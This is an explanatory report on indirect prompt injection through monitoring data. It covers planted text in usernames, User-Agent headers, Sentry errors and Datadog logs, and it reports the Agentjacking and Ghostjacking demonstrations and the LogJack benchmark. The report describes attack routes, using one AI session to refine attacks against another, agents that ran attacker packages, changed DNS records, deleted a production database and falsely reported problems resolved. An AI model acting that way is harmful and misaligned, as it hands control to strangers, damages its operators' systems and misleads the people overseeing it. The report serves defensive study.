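# Attack surfaces created by monitoring, alerting and automated checks in AI agent systems

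## How monitoring text reaches an AI agent

Monitoring tracks a running system, such as a web shop or cloud account, through the logs, errors, metrics and traces it records, which engineers call telemetry. Rules and detectors check the telemetry and send an alert when something may need attention. For decades people read these alerts, but many organisations now send them to an AI agent. They also add automated checks to their agents and code, which review proposed changes, scan inputs or block risky commands. These connections save a lot of work, but they also give outsiders a way in, because much of what monitoring records is text that outsiders wrote.

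### One stream of text

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, such as a shell (a command line) or a cloud provider's interface. On each turn, the surrounding software gives the model text and the model generates more. If that output requests a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next turn. Some calls only fetch information, while others, called state-changing actions, alter something outside the agent, such as a file or a DNS record (which ties a domain name to a server).

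An agent's context is all the text the model has when it decides what to do next. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) says this includes the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, memory, earlier turns and untrusted outside material. Some of this text arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. MCP can connect an agent to a log store, but Bousetouane notes that it does not determine whether the text returned is trustworthy.

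The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. Attackers used to type fragments of database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers mark outside text with delimiters, role labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

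Prompt injection is direct when an attacker types instructions to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants them in material that an agent reads while doing someone else's task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

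Role labels don't settle the matter because a model can judge the role of a passage by how it sounds, whatever its tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran it on a conversation about gardening. It gave passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when they were correctly tagged, 83% when every tag was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags.

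In the same paper's test of how this affects behaviour, an agent with shell access had to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The bare command worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. Adding forged reasoning in the target model's style raised success to 56–70%. Rewording such forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument cut their success from 61% to 10%.

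Even without a boundary, many attacks fail because training teaches models to refuse them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

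Other tests found quite different success rates. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, judged 19.6% of its attack runs successful on average, and 26.3% of runs against GPT-5. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), one fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 or the Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 5 in at least 150 runs each, but it succeeded in every run against GPT-4.1. As the GPT-5 results show, a success rate measured with one set of attacks is a poor guide to how well the same model resists others.

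### A failed login at an online shop

A stranger could go to an online shop's login page, enter any password, and type a message in the username box to whoever investigates failed logins, claiming that the fix is a particular change to the shop's cloud settings.

The web application treats the sentence as a name, finds no matching customer and refuses the login. So far only the stranger has written any of the text, and treating it as a name does no harm because a wrong name doesn't let anyone log in.

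Next the application writes a log record. The time and event type come from the application, the source address comes from the network connection, and the username field holds the stranger's sentence word for word. Nothing in the record marks which text the stranger wrote. The username is an attacker-writable field, meaning a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) also lists the requested web address, DNS queries and the User-Agent header, where a browser identifies itself. In the log store, the whole record is treated as the application's account of events, which is correct except for the username field.

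A rule then counts failed logins and raises an alert at, say, twenty from one address in five minutes. The stranger can therefore choose when to trigger the alert by submitting the form twenty times. A member of the shop's security team wrote the alert's title and severity, and the rule copies the username underneath as a useful detail, without interpreting it. Whoever receives the alert will assume that it all comes from the security team's own system, although the stranger wrote the username.

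The alert starts an agent that has access to the shop's cloud account. When setting up the automation, an employee gave the agent a standing instruction to investigate the alert and fix the cause. The stranger's sentence appears a few lines below that instruction in the same context. It arrives without its provenance, the record of who could have written it and which components it passed through. If the agent searches the logs for related events, it fetches more of the stranger's text, this time in the results of its own query.

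Finally, the agent may call a tool. The cloud interface checks that the credentials belong to the shop's agent, then treats the call as the shop's own request and makes the change. The stranger can therefore cause the change without ever having an account.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security firm LevelBlue, is the closest published match. (A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and systems that review an organisation's security alerts; a SIEM is the software that gathers the events for them.) The firm's consultant put instructions into the username of a failed remote login over SSH, and a model summarising the log reported a false source address. He then tried Windows, where the documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters. The event log kept all 120 characters he typed into the username field and another 120 in the domain field, which was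 enough room for a planted instruction, and the summary named the wrong workstation. He gives no success rates and doesn't name the models, so the tests show that the route exists but reveal little about how often it works. They produced only misleading summaries and did not change any system.

*LogJack* (2026) describes agents that read cloud logs and often hold tools for running infrastructure commands. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that is triggered by an alert. Their bait is a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud that no legitimate user has reason to open. Any contact with it produces log events, a function groups the events into sessions, and the agent investigates each session through MCP tools. They point out that the attacker chooses the object names and User-Agent strings, and that the provider records both verbatim. None of the six earlier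 systems they compare with theirs treats telemetry as untrusted. Their own prototype groups events only by fields that the provider derives itself, but it lacks the other protections they specify, which they call a precondition for production use.

An attacker can also resubmit a login form many times with little effort. CAISI ran five hijacking tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Current models resist hijacking better, but repeated submissions still improve the attacker's chances.

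### Monitoring as a carrier

A check can add attack surface by carrying outside text into the agent's context, as the shop's log and alert rule do. It can also be the attacker's target, because it has to read hostile input. Or it can be a privileged component that runs code or holds credentials that an attacker would like to use. A single product can add attack surface in all three ways.

Suspicious text is harder to filter out of monitoring data than out of email or web pages. A mail filter can discard a suspicious message with little loss, but a security log has to record apparent attacks, and investigators need exactly what the attacker sent. Monitoring rules are also more likely to flag a request the stranger it looks, which puts it in front of an agent. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the security firm Tenet used this against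 Cloudflare's firewall, whose record of a blocked request delivered the planted text, and did something similar with reports in the error tracker Sentry. A decoy like Manivannan and Alharthi's is the most extreme case because it is meant for attackers to interact with, and if it accepts uploads, they can write whatever they like there for a defender to read.

An alert also looks more authoritative than a web page, which is plainly someone else's. It comes from the organisation's own systems with a rule name, a severity and often a recommended fix, and the agent's task is to act on it. The findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that text phrased like a remediation step could gain authority from its phrasing alone. This is an extrapolation, because their main experiments used text that imitated users and the model's own reasoning, not alerts.

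Attackers were putting hostile text in logs long before language models existed. In classic log injection, an attacker puts a line break into a username so that the rest of the input appears in the log file as a separate, apparently genuine entry. Log4Shell, a far more serious vulnerability disclosed in December 2021, let attackers take over a server by getting a string into its log, for example through a username or a User-Agent header. Log4j, a logging library used in many Java programs, expanded certain expressions in the strings it logged, and one kind of expression could make the server contact an outside address and load code from it. Log4j's maintainers fixed this by removing the feature that expanded expressions in logged strings. A model that investigates logs has to interpret what it reads, so there is no equivalent feature to remove.

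### Targets, privileges and the confused deputy

Attackers target a check when its verdict stands in their way. A guardrail is an automated check that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. A triage model in a SOC sorts alerts into harmless and serious. An attacker may want such a component to pass something dangerous, to stall, or to block legitimate work. Keyword filters had a milder version of this problem, because attackers could evade them but could not give them a different task.

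Many checks also have more access than the things they check. A build pipeline, the automated steps that test, check and publish code after someone proposes a change, may run a stranger's code on a machine that stores publishing credentials. A hook is a command that an agent's software runs automatically at a set point, such as before each tool call, and it typically runs with the user's permissions. Nakajima (2026), in slides for the Black Hat Asia security conference, notes that incident-response tools often run with elevated privileges and asks what a successful injection would do there. Nakajima's scenario starts from a compromised Windows machine connected to a response tool that an AI agent operates through MCP.

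In computer security, a confused deputy is a component tricked into using its own legitimate permissions for someone else. The term dates to Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at a commercial timesharing company. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. To monitor usage, the operators had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded statistics on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

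Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was a capability, a single token that combines a file's name with the right to write to it, so that users can pass on only the access they already have. The shop's agent is in the compiler's position. It acts on a stranger's request with the shop's permissions, and the cloud interface that receives the call can check only the permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will fully mitigate the flaw, so he emphasizes ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do.

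### Planted instructions and planted false facts

The sentence in the username box could be an instruction to change a setting, or it could be a false claim that some setting caused the failures, leaving the agent to draw its own conclusion. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists planted instructions under prompt injection and tampered telemetry under data poisoning.

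Telling operator text from tool text is only a partial defence. A model that could do this perfectly would ignore a planted command, but it would still believe a planted fact, because logs are meant to supply facts. The danger is clearest in AIOps, the use of AI to diagnose and repair faults in running IT systems, where a wrong diagnosis leads directly to a wrong repair. An attacker can also mislead an agent without writing any text. For example, five hundred failed logins from a rented server create accurate log records that can still lead an investigation to the wrong culprit.

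An instruction planted in monitoring text can lead an agent to give an analyst false information. In LevelBlue's Windows test, the planted text was an instruction to the model, and the resulting summary for the analyst falsely reported failed logins from a payroll computer and recommended a review of that computer's address. Manivannan and Alharthi particularly worry about this outcome because an analyst has good reason to believe an agent whose other reports were accurate.

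## Planted error reports and firewall logs in Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog

The online shop was invented, but Tenet, an Israeli startup, has tried the same kind of attack on real products. In June 2026 it showed that a false error report could lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code, and named the attack Agentjacking. On 9 August, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Tenet's Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov presented a follow-up, Ghostjacking, which also used a firewall's log and a second monitoring service.

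Nearly every published figure about the two attacks comes from Tenet, which sells protection against attacks of this kind. TechSpective's *Tenet Security Bets It Can Predict What Rogue AI Agents Will Do* (2026) reports that the company raised $6 million in seed funding for software that predicts an agent's next action and blocks it if harmful.

### A reporting key that anyone can use

Sentry collects errors from running software. When a web page crashes in a customer's browser, code on the page sends Sentry the error message, the chain of function calls that led to it, and details such as the browser version. The code identifies the project the report belongs to with a Data Source Name (DSN), an address that contains a key.

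The DSN is public because the code that uses it runs on the visitor's computer, where anyone can read it. Sentry therefore lets anyone with the DSN submit new events but not read existing ones. This was reasonable when only people read the reports, since someone misusing the DSN could do little more than waste a developer's time.

In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the attacker copies the DSN, a key for sending errors to Sentry, from the target's website. Sentry accepts arbitrary content from anyone with this key, so the attacker needs no special permission to post a single invented error. The error includes a passage that poses as a resolution. Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that the attacker formats it in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and code blocks.

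The developer connects a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to Sentry's MCP server and gives it permission to read the project's errors. When the developer asks the agent to fix an open issue, the server returns the planted error along with the real ones. According to Tenet Security, the false resolution has the same appearance and structure as Sentry's own repair guidance. The connection establishes that the response came from Sentry, but the agent cannot check who wrote the error.

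The last permission is the agent's ability to run shell commands. The planted fix has the agent run npx, a standard tool that downloads a JavaScript package and runs it in one step. Developers use npx often, so it doesn't look out of place in a fix. The attacker's package runs on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. It can reach the Amazon cloud keys, GitHub tokens and Sentry tokens stored in environment variables, as well as git credentials and the addresses of private code repositories.

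The attack doesn't require anyone to break into anything. Hackread reports that Tenet calls it an "Authorized Intent Chain" because each step uses access that someone granted on purpose. The developer's request is also part of the chain, since asking for a repair gives the agent a reason to act on any repair instructions it finds.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* both report that instructing agents to ignore untrusted data didn't reliably stop them from running the planted command. This is probably because the model still had to work out which data was untrusted, and the attacker had formatted the passage to look like Sentry's advice.

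### How many agents ran the code

Tenet Security counted 2,388 exposed organisations. This appears to be a count of reachable keys, because SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* says that Tenet found nearly 2,400 DSNs, the keys used to send errors to Sentry, in places such as website JavaScript and public GitHub repositories. Any site that reports browser errors to Sentry publishes such a key. The count therefore shows how many organisations a stranger could send false errors to. This is a much weaker finding than 2,388 hijackable agents, because a hijack also requires someone at the organisation to connect an agent to Sentry and let it run commands.

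The number of agents that acted is a better measure of real danger. Tenet Security puts it at more than 100 "in controlled testing". Hackread describes assistants at more than 100 organisations running Tenet's validation code, and TechSpective (2026) says that one of them belonged to a company worth roughly $250 billion. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Tenet used disclosure headers and collected a limited set of metadata instead of stealing secrets. This is the most persuasive evidence in either disclosure because the tests reached working agents with whatever permissions their owners had given them, and it shows that some real developers had all the necessary permissions in place.

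Press accounts differ on what Tenet's 85% success rate measures. Infosecurity Magazine reports it as the rate across the most popular coding agents and links it to the more than 100 real targets. Forkast's coverage of the August talk applies it to a different attack, in which Sentry's own AI agent passes the false fix to Cursor. Infosecurity Magazine's earlier account is more likely to be right, since coverage of the June disclosure already included the figure. If so, a coding agent ran the planted command in 85% of tests of the original Sentry attack.

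The 85% figure probably comes, at least in part, from runs in which Tenet controlled the agent and could count the failures. It can't be the share of exposed organisations, because 100 agents would be only about 4% of 2,388. It would also be hard to calculate from the live targets alone, because Tenet could receive a signal only when an agent ran the test code. Tenet would receive nothing if an agent read the false error and ignored it, or if nobody at the organisation asked an agent about the error.

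Tenet's success rate is also far higher than any model's rate in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the competition averaged over every participant's attempts, including many bad ideas, while Tenet reported the results of an attack it had already developed. A real attacker would also discard the bad ideas first, so Tenet's rate is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve against a vulnerable setup. It is less useful for estimating how often a randomly chosen setup would fail.

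### Seer's restatement of the planted fix

Sentry also has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors and suggests fixes. In the version of the attack that Tenet presented in August, the false error passes through Seer before it reaches the coding agent. According to SC Media, Cursor calls the Sentry MCP server, and Seer reads the error and returns an analysis that presents the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then runs the malicious package. Tenet calls this "agent-to-agent lateral movement", after the term for an intruder's movement from one computer to others on the same network.

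Seer needs very little access for this to work. It only has to read error reports and send an analysis to the coding agent, which runs the command with the developer's permission. Someone reviewing Seer alone could reasonably conclude that it was harmless, since it never runs the command. If they reviewed only Cursor, they would see it acting on advice from an established vendor's diagnostic tool, as the developer set it up to do.

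The relay through Seer also makes it harder to tell where the content came from. When the coding agent reads the error directly, the stranger's words are still in the fields of an error report. A developer could set a rule to treat all such fields as untrusted, because anyone with the DSN can fill them in. Once Seer has restated the fix, the same content appears in an analysis from Sentry. A label naming Seer as the author would be accurate but misleading, because the idea of running that package came from the stranger.

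A useful provenance record would therefore have to cover everything Seer read while producing the analysis. If any of that text came from an outsider, the analysis would count as outsider text too, however Seer had phrased it. Seer reads error reports, and anyone can submit those to a project with a public DSN, so this rule would mark most of its output for such projects as untrusted. Relaxing the rule would require deciding which of Seer's conclusions the outsider's text had influenced, which can't be done with a simple label.

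When Seer restates the fix, it may change the wording but keep the command, which can also defeat filters that look for known attack text. A developer who sees the same fix in the error report and in Seer's analysis may take the agreement as confirmation, although both recommendations come from the person who planted the report.

### A blocked request and a changed domain

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall (WAF) refuses requests that look like attacks. Ghostjacking depends on Cloudflare blocking a request. The attacker sends one that it will block, with the planted text in the User-Agent header. Cloudflare answers with a 403 error, the standard code for a forbidden request, and records the header word for word. Tenet named its talk after this step, and Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* gives the title as "Your WAF Blocked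 Us, That Was The Exploit".

The attacker only needs to be able to send a web request. The planted text imitates a security scanner's output and includes a "finding" about the site's DNS settings. It stays in the log until someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests.

In Tenet's demonstration, that agent was Cursor. According to SC Media, it could read Cloudflare's records through one MCP connection and change Cloudflare's settings through a tool on another. After reading the false finding, it changed the domain's A record, which holds the server's numeric address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one domain name an alias for another. These changes let the attacker redirect the site's web and email traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that the agent then reported the issue as resolved, so the person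 who asked for the review would have little reason to look further.

The firewall worked correctly and blocked the request before it reached the website. The damage was possible because the agent could both read the log and change the domain. With read access alone, it could still have given the analyst bad advice, but it couldn't have acted on that advice itself.

Tenet reports that the attack succeeded 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. If that means exactly ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Even a 56% success rate would be alarming for an agent that can redirect a company's traffic. But the result comes from one attack text and one configuration, and other researchers got a different result using different planted text on the same model.

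Tenet also used AI to develop an attack. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's account of a laboratory test with two separate AI sessions, one as attacker and one as target, with memory switched off so that neither had information about the other. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and the attacking session tried again until the target carried out the attack. An outsider could do the same in private with the model that a victim uses, then send the victim the finished text once, so the victim's logs would show none of the failed attempts.

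Estimates of how many organisations are exposed vary widely. Tenet found at least 48 with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare MCP setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine says the known users of the setup include a trillion-dollar technology company, a global payments provider and a leading AI research lab. Forkast reports an estimate of more than 15,000 organisations.

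Infosecurity Magazine also opens its article by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This seems to be based on market share, since the article says that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company using either product is exposed to this attack only if it also connects an agent that can read the records and take a harmful action. The count of 48 "potentially susceptible" organisations is more useful, although that phrase describes a configuration and doesn't mean that Tenet hijacked an agent at each one.

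### Datadog's client tokens

Datadog collects logs and performance data, and like Sentry it can receive reports directly from visitors' browsers. To enable this, it gives customers a client token to put in their web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens. Some were in page source, and others were in HTTP headers that tell browsers where to send reports, for example when a page tries to load something its security policy forbids. Browsers need the address to send reports, so a token in the address is visible to every visitor.

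A token lets an outsider create log entries, and Tenet used one to plant a fake urgent diagnostic message with a false fix. When an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, the agent read the entry through its Datadog connection and used its shell access to run a malicious package with npx. According to SecurityWeek, the agent sent out environment secrets and cloud credentials. SC Media reports that Tenet demonstrated the attack on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, but gives no success rate.

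Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers can leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. A company that deletes the false log entry and replaces its stolen keys could therefore still have a compromised agent.

Tenet argues that the same weakness exists wherever an agent reads outside data and can also act on it. Its other examples are Splunk (a log platform) connected to a build system, and Datadog connected to Kubernetes (which manages running applications). Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), adds intrusion alerts, fraud alerts, support tickets, vendor bulletins and the mailboxes where people report abuse and phishing. A support desk has to accept messages from strangers, so keeping attackers out of the data source is seldom possible. Brown recommends treating these systems as open to anyone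 and limiting what an agent may do with the text it reads there.

### The platforms' replies

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sentry acknowledged the issue but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a global filter that blocks a "specific payload string". CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that Sentry named middleware, software that sits between other components, as the place for a defence.

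Sentry has a good case that it can't reliably block false reports. Genuine and invented crash reports can both arrive from unknown computers, with the same public key and in the same format. Requiring a secret key would break error reporting from browsers, because the secret would have to go into the page. Checking which website a report claims to come from wouldn't help much, since a program outside a browser can claim any origin.

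The argument is weaker for what happens after Sentry accepts a report, because Sentry controls how its MCP server presents errors to agents. It could remove formatting that imitates its own guidance, mark which fields outsiders can write, and keep Seer's conclusions separate from text that Seer found in the report. A language model might still follow planted instructions, but these changes would remove some of the disguise that Tenet's attack relied on. The string filter does much less, because an attacker can reword the planted text.

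Tenet reported the August attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. Its researchers told SC Media that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk. They also said that the pattern across the three services was "a design reality" which the platforms accept they cannot fix at their end. This is Tenet's summary of the companies' position, and the coverage includes no statements from Cloudflare or Datadog.

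Tenet found a separate flaw that Anthropic was able to patch before the talk. A poisoned document could lead Claude Desktop to send data out of its network sandbox. The document carried an access token from the attacker's environment, and the gateway that controls outgoing traffic wrongly accepted it in the victim's environment. In the Cloudflare attack, by contrast, the firewall correctly blocked the request, the log correctly recorded it, and the cloud interface received valid credentials.

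### Tenet's defences and the evidence for real attacks

Tenet published agent-jackstop, a free, open-source tool for Cursor and Claude Code. According to SC Media, the tool denies outbound network access by default, requires a person to approve any command, instructs the agent to treat tool output as untrusted, and prevents programs started by the agent from reading credentials.

These measures differ a good deal in strength. Tenet says that denying network access is enough on its own to stop the agent from downloading the attacker's package and to stop stolen data from leaving. It would do less against the Cloudflare attack, because the harmful change uses the same access to Cloudflare that the agent needs for its ordinary work. The instruction about untrusted output looks weakest, because agents in Tenet's June tests ran the planted command despite similar instructions. Blocking credential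 reads limits the loss if a malicious package runs. Human approval depends on the person spotting a bad command that looks like a routine fix.

Tenet's researchers told SC Media that sandboxes and prompt hardening aren't enough, and that the fix is to monitor an agent as it runs and stop it before it acts. Tenet sells a product that does this. Monitoring each action could help in the Cloudflare case, where a network rule has to let the agent's traffic through. For the Sentry and Datadog thefts, Tenet's advice suggests that a simple network restriction would help a lot.

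An attack made up of authorised steps can still involve unusual actions, which a company can monitor. It can raise an alarm when a new package contacts an unfamiliar server, or when a DNS record changes outside planned maintenance. Tenet Security calls the attack "invisible to every security control" because each step is authorised, but that claim is too broad. Tenet has good grounds for the narrower claim that a valid login and a permitted command won't set off an alarm by themselves.

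Nobody outside Tenet appears to have published a reproduction of either attack. There is also little evidence of criminal use. CPO Magazine says it is unclear whether anyone has exploited Agentjacking in the wild, and *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, from another security vendor, PointGuard AI, describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Tech Jacks Solutions did report active exploitation of Agentjacking up to 21 June, but noted that it could not open two supporting sources and had confirmed only Tenet's disclosure. The best evidence that the Sentry route works outside a laboratory still comes from Tenet itself, which got agents at more than 100 organisations to run its code.

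## The LogJack benchmark of instructions hidden in cloud logs

Tenet refined a few attack texts and tried them on a few products. Comparing models requires giving them all the same planted text under the same conditions, as Harsh Shah did for cloud logs in *LogJack*. Shah tested eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026. Shah works at Amazon, whose cloud the benchmark uses, but did the study independently.

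### Records, prompts and measures

The benchmark has 42 records, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. They come from five sources: application logs, error reports, build output, the audit trail of a cloud account, and logs from short programs that run on demand. Shah stored them as real resources in Amazon's cloud, with realistic text around each attack.

Shah wrote the attacks by hand. Some use blatant phrases about overriding the system. Others present a harmful command as the documented fix and cite an invented runbook, a written procedure for handling incidents. Still others split the command across lines or bury it in structured data. Most try to make the agent grant permissions, copy out data, change settings or create resources. Six try to make it run code of the attacker's choice, known as remote code execution.

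The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's test software intercepted every command and classified it without running it. Shah tested each model on each record five times under each of three system prompts, for a total of 5,040 conversations. The "active" prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should only report its findings and not carry out fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out a fix directly once it had found one.

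The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matches the planted one verbatim. The influence rate is the share with any dangerous command, including one the model composed itself. A command counts as dangerous if it matches any of a set of text patterns for actions such as permission changes, credential access, deletions, and downloads piped straight into a shell.

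The hijack rate may understate the attacker's success. Each conversation ended at the first dangerous command, so a trial counts only towards the influence rate if the model ran a risky command of its own first, even if it would have run the planted one next. The same applies if the model ran a slightly altered version of the planted command. *LogJack* describes the influence rate as the lower bound, but stopping early can't reduce that rate, because one dangerous command is enough for a trial to count towards it.

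### Results by model

These are the results under the active prompt. Each model had 160 attack trials and 50 control trials.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Attack trials in which the model noticed the injection | Control trials with a dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 15 | 1 |
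| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 14 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 16 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 34 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 128 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 115 | 0 |

Sonnet never issued the planted command as its first dangerous one, though 160 trials can't rule out a hijack rate of about 2%. It did issue dangerous commands in 31 trials. Shah describes these as investigation and repair commands that the model came up with itself under the influence of the planted text. Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 control trials with harmless records, which supports this reading. It is less clear how much damage these commands would have done, because Shah didn't validate the text patterns used to flag them, and a pattern for credential access could flag a reasonable step in an investigation.

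Tenet's Cloudflare attack usually worked against the same model, but Tenet reworked its text after each refusal, while Shah used a fixed set. Sonnet's result of zero is good evidence that it resists ordinary handwritten attacks in logs, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can practise on it first.

Disguising the instructions made some models much more likely to follow them. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but followed a disguised one, which cited an invented procedure number, in all five. Devstral justified a planted change to permissions by saying that the logs documented the resolution. These results fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a passage's role partly by how it sounds.

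Six of the eight models issued commands for remote code execution under the active prompt. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials. Neither Claude model did so under any prompt. Encouragement to act raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28, but Llama's fell to 19. Shah doesn't explain the drop.

The passive prompt had a much larger effect. Llama's hijack rate fell to 30.0%, Gemini's to 1.9%, and every other model's to 0.6% or zero. Tenet had found that telling agents to ignore untrusted data didn't work reliably. A ban on carrying out fixes is easier to follow because the model doesn't have to decide which text to trust. However, Shah didn't write attacks to get round the ban. A team that wants automatic repairs also can't use it. A team that only wants a report could remove the command tools altogether, which would stop even Llama from running a planted command.

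Prompts also helped in a test of agents that manage computer networks, but more attacks succeeded despite them. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) planted instructions and false approvals in material such as tickets, alerts and logs. Three small open models chose an unsafe tool in 82.5% of 240 attack cases without a safety prompt, and in 25.6% with one.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

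Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the injection in 128 of 160 trials and issued dangerous commands in 25. Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are distinct capabilities. This is plausible, but the totals don't establish it, because all 25 of those trials could be among the 32 in which Opus noticed nothing. Shah doesn't report how many trials involved both detection and dangerous commands, or how he decided that a model had noticed an attack.

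Comparing models gives the claim some support. Opus noticed attacks more often than Sonnet, but it issued the planted command in 14 trials, while Sonnet never did. GPT-4o and Devstral noticed attacks about equally often, but GPT-4o's hijack rate was more than three times Devstral's.

One case with Gemini 2.5 Pro is more convincing because the model identified the planted text as suspicious and issued the dangerous command in the same conversation. It removed the address that would have received stolen data, then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting. It apparently thought the address was the only problem and the rest was a legitimate fix.

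Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, counted how often an agent used cautionary wording and also acted on planted instructions in the same run. In one experiment, an agent reviewed a proposed code change containing a comment with planted instructions to take actions that the system prompt explicitly prohibited. In all 59 runs where the comment was disguised as an automated security scan, GPT-4.1-mini used cautionary wording and also took at least one action that Leong counted as execution.

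Both of Leong's measures are broad. Reading the file of secrets was enough to count as execution. Without the runs that counted only for that reason, GPT-4.1-mini's rate across four versions of the comment was 65%, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 and 5% for GPT-5.1. Leong classed a run as cautious if a keyword search found phrases such as "should not", so some of these runs may contain standard safety language even though the model didn't recognize an attack. The results are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's warnings as a safeguard, because a model can write a warning and request the tool call anyway, and the call will go through unless the surrounding software or a person stops it.

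### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the control trials, where the logs contained no planted instructions. Some of the control records in *LogJack* describe incidents that engineers had already resolved and include the commands they used. A model that recognizes that these commands were already run has no reason to run them again. Shah argues that an agent that runs every command it finds in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

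Opus issued dangerous commands in 18% of control trials and 15.6% of attack trials. The attacks therefore didn't make it issue dangerous commands more often overall, although 14 of the 25 it issued in the attack trials were the attacker's. With the passive prompt, no model issued a dangerous command in the control trials.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline to study this problem on a larger scale. In one, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database. To recreate this incident, they built a code repository whose tests wiped the production database, and a matched control whose tests used a temporary one. An agent that ran the tests to check its work would destroy data only in the first. Across all the incidents, five current models caused harm in 18–33% of sessions, compared with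 at most 1% in the controls.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker, but in none of the 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. Of the 72 incidents in the researchers' catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker and two were prompt injections.

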